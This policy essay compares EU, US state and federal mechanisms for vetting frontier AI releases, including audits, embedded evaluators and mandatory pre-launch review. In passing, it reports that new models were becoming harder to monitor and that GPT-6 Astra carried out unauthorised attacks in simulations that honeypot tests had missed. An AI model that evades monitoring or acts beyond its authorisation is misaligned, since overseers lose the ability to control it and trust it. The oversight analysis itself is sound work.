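Companies must meet the AI Act's duties whether or not they sign the voluntary Code. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that they may show compliance in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta declined to sign when the Code came out in July 2025, so it must show compliance by other means. The Code's objectives, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

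The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. A fine of that size could change a launch decision if the company thought the Commission was likely to impose it.

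The AI Office took its first formal step three weeks later, when it sent requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48 instead says that more than 30 companies' replies concerned safety and security, so it is unclear how many developers had to answer questions about their risk reviews. A request doesn't mean a company has broken the law, but a misleading answer can lead to a fine, and an insufficient one can lead the AI Office to test the model itself.

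*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their safety incidents. The Commission asked how many there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about test results and computing power.

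The Code requires each Model Report to include at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from every relevant test. If a software fault spoiled 10% of the runs in a test and made the model look weaker than it was, five samples would have only a 41% chance of including a spoiled run, while 30 samples would have a 96% chance. The AI Office can demand more samples, but it then needs people to read them.

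The AI Office's unit for evaluating models had only 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A year earlier, the Code's chairs had supported calls for 100 people in the Office's safety unit and 200 across everyone implementing the law. They had also recommended copying the UK's AI Security Institute, which approaches technical candidates directly and pays well above normal government rates. A team of 36 can examine a few models closely but can't repeat every developer's assessment, so in practice most models will go on sale based on the company's own review.

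### California, New York and Illinois

American state laws rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. This creates a scheduled review of internal use, which the release gate does not cover, but the public does not see the summaries.

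SB 53 sets no level of risk above which a developer must withhold a model. It does require a company to follow its own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so a company that had promised to withhold a dangerous model could not lawfully ignore that promise. But the company may change the promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic, for example, could still have dropped its promise to pause, provided it did so openly. The law gives voluntary commitments some legal force, which also gives companies a reason to make fewer of them.

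New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes duties similar to California's but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, instead of California's usual 15 days. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped this ban and moved closer to California's. Illinois' SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028.

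| Rules | Main duties | Could they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Full assessment, Model Report, incident reports | Yes, if the company's own criteria are not met or the Commission intervenes |
| California's SB 53 | Published framework, release report, summaries of internal-use risk | Only if the company's own framework forbids the release |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | No general ban on releasing a dangerous model |
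| Illinois' SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Not through the audit alone |

An annual audit is too slow to gate releases at companies that launch several models a year. It can still deter a company from skipping its own procedure, because an auditor will later compare the record with the rules. OpenAI's directors did not know about a test of GPT-4 in India that had gone ahead without approval, and an auditor who asked to see the approval for each deployment could have found that this one was missing.

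None of these rules clearly requires outside approval before a company uses a model internally. The Code requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market, but a model kept inside the company never reaches that point. Other laws may still cover internal use. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed AI laws in the United States and the EU, and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release. Some definitions explicitly included internal use. Companies have little reason to adopt the broader reading until a regulator or court tests it.

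Stix and colleagues also proposed an oversight board for internal deployment, supported by a technical team that would monitor how employees used the models. Before internal use began, the company would write a system card and share it with selected staff and government agencies. This would give regulators evidence earlier than a quarterly summary would, but sharing the card with more people would increase the risk of leaks.

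### Auditors inside the company

A regulator that depends on company reports needs some assurance that those reports are accurate. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose that developers adopt internal audit, which is already standard in banks and listed companies. Internal auditors examine how an organisation manages risk and report directly to the board. They don't run the controls they examine, so they have less reason to defend them.

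The auditors would first have to decide what to examine. A *model-level* audit checks whether tests of dangerous abilities are sound and whether filters withstand attack. A *system-level* audit checks what surrounds the model, including access controls, logs, monitoring and protection of the weights. A *governance-level* audit examines who may approve a release, how staff can raise objections and when leaders may override the reviewers.

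Gomez and colleagues expect model-level audits to give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but also to cost the most, cause the most delay and go out of date fastest. Outside organisations already do some model-level audits. There is much less sign that anyone audits systems or governance, so those are the better place to start. A system-level auditor who tried a forbidden request on each platform could have discovered that Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off for contractors.

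The paper rates governance audits as cheap and slow to become outdated, on the grounds that decision-making structures rarely change. That seems too optimistic for AI companies. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in about five months, and Google replaced three named councils with an unnamed function. An auditor would need to check the rules in force at each release, not just those in force on the day of the audit.

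Staffing involves a trade-off between independence and secrecy. An in-house team knows the company and keeps sensitive information inside it, but its members depend on the company for their careers. An outside firm is more independent, but it has to receive details that a thief or a hostile state would value. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists. Different auditors could then see different levels of detail, and they could view the most sensitive material only in a secure room or for a limited time.

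Deciding how often to audit is similarly difficult. The paper cites an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover about three models that were already released. Continuous auditing would keep up with releases, but it would take time from the safety staff who have to prepare the next review. A sensible compromise would be an annual audit of governance, more frequent checks that critical safeguards are running, and a quick audit after any serious incident.

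No AI company has yet shown that internal audit makes its releases safer. The auditors' approval could also become one more sign-off that everyone else relies on, especially in a company whose founder dominates the board. Still, the proposal is modest and practical because it uses an established profession to answer a question that signatories to the Code already face: whether someone independent of the work can assure the board that the procedure is sound.

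### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could watch tests as they happen and object before a release, while the outside review of an Anthropic Risk Report usually ends after management has decided.

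The value of the arrangement will depend on its terms. An evaluator who can see everything but publish nothing mainly helps the company, and one whose access the company can end at any time has a reason to soften criticism. People who work beside a team for months may also come to share its assumptions, as NASA's engineers did about damaged O-rings. Appointing evaluators for fixed terms, giving them a right to publish and requiring the company to answer each objection in writing before launch would reduce these problems. The Code offers a template for the right to publish. When outside evaluators test a released model, the company normally may not block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

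On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord on advanced AI at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). These checks are similar to those in the European Code and the internal audit proposal, and the accord extends them to Meta, which had declined to sign the Code.

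The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. A company that dismissed its auditor would break a promise and might be embarrassed, but the risk of embarrassment did not stop Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause. The signatories could make their commitments easier to check by publishing the auditor's name, the scope of the work and at least a summary of the findings. Without these details, an external auditor could satisfy the accord by confirming only that a review took place.

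### The case for mandatory vetting

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the American think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues for a mandatory review of frontier models. Someone outside the company would decide whether each model was safe to release, and the company could not sell a model that failed. At present, companies can choose whether to submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, and can stop cooperating. Sexton considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic testing.

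Sexton supports his case with the suspension of Claude Fable 5. On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that in effect cut off access to the model worldwide. The order came after another company found a jailbreak and alerted officials who had taken no part in earlier safety tests, not after a systematic evaluation. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities, according to Sexton, but faced no such order. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made the model safe.

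The episode shows that the United States government can already stop a model, but it has no published criteria or predictable procedure for doing so. Sexton writes that he does not want to give the government a standing veto because it already has one. His proposal would still create a veto, but a statute would limit it and officials would have to justify its use with evidence. That would be better than an unexplained order, whether or not the decision about Fable 5 was right.

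His comparison with other industries is less persuasive. He lists cars, medicines and nuclear technology as products that the United States vets before they reach the public. But American carmakers mostly certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the government checks afterwards. Medicines are a better precedent, but drug regulators have clinical trial results to examine, and no equally reliable test exists for catastrophic risk from an AI model.

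Sexton considers two possible reviewers. CAISI could decide for itself, with easy access to classified information about threats, or the government could license private *independent verification organisations* to examine developers' claims. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, takes the second approach. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. But the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before each launch whether to release the model.

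Private verifiers might work faster than an agency and be harder for the White House to influence. But the companies they examine would pay them, so a strict verifier could lose business to a lenient one. The government could weaken this incentive to be lenient by assigning verifiers or paying them from a common levy. Political influence would remain a risk, because under the bill the Secretary would still make the final decision.

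The financial part of the cost objection is easier to answer. Sexton wants CAISI to have at least $100 million a year. If it reviewed 20 models a year on $100 million, it would have $5 million for each, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Preparing a file would burden small developers more than large ones, so vetting could also protect the leading companies from competition. Limiting vetting to the most capable models would reduce this problem.

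Delay is the more serious drawback. Developers release models every few months, and government agencies can take years to decide. An outside review also adds less if the company's own review works. Suppose again that one model in ten has a serious fault and that the company catches half of them. If the outside reviewer catches half of the rest, it stops one bad release for every 40 models. The review is then worthwhile only if a bad release does more than 40 times as much damage as the delay to each model. That might well be true of a model that could help to cause a catastrophe, but not of most updates.

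The calculation also holds only if the second reviewer can find faults the first one missed. An agency that just reread the company's test results would find few. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own simulations of GPT-6 Astra and saw unauthorised attacks that OpenAI's honeypot tests had not indicated, so independent testing is worth considerably more than independent approval of the company's own results.

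Political misuse is the hardest objection to answer. An administration could delay a company it disliked or rush one it favoured through review, and secrecy about security threats would make either hard to detect. Sexton proposes equal treatment, published evaluations where possible, and orders that expire unless officials renew them. A right of appeal to a court would strengthen these remedies. The strongest protection would be a private verifier or an agency whose head the president could not easily dismiss, but either would find it harder to get classified information.

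A vetting law would also have to specify what happens when the reviewer runs out of time. If the model goes on sale automatically, a company could benefit from submitting a confusing file late, and an understaffed agency would approve models by default. If the model stays off the market, officials could block it indefinitely by doing nothing. One solution would be to allow a limited release to vetted users after a fixed period and require the agency to give written reasons for refusing a wider release. The company could then start earning money while the reviewers gather evidence, but this would not work for open weights, which a developer can't take back.
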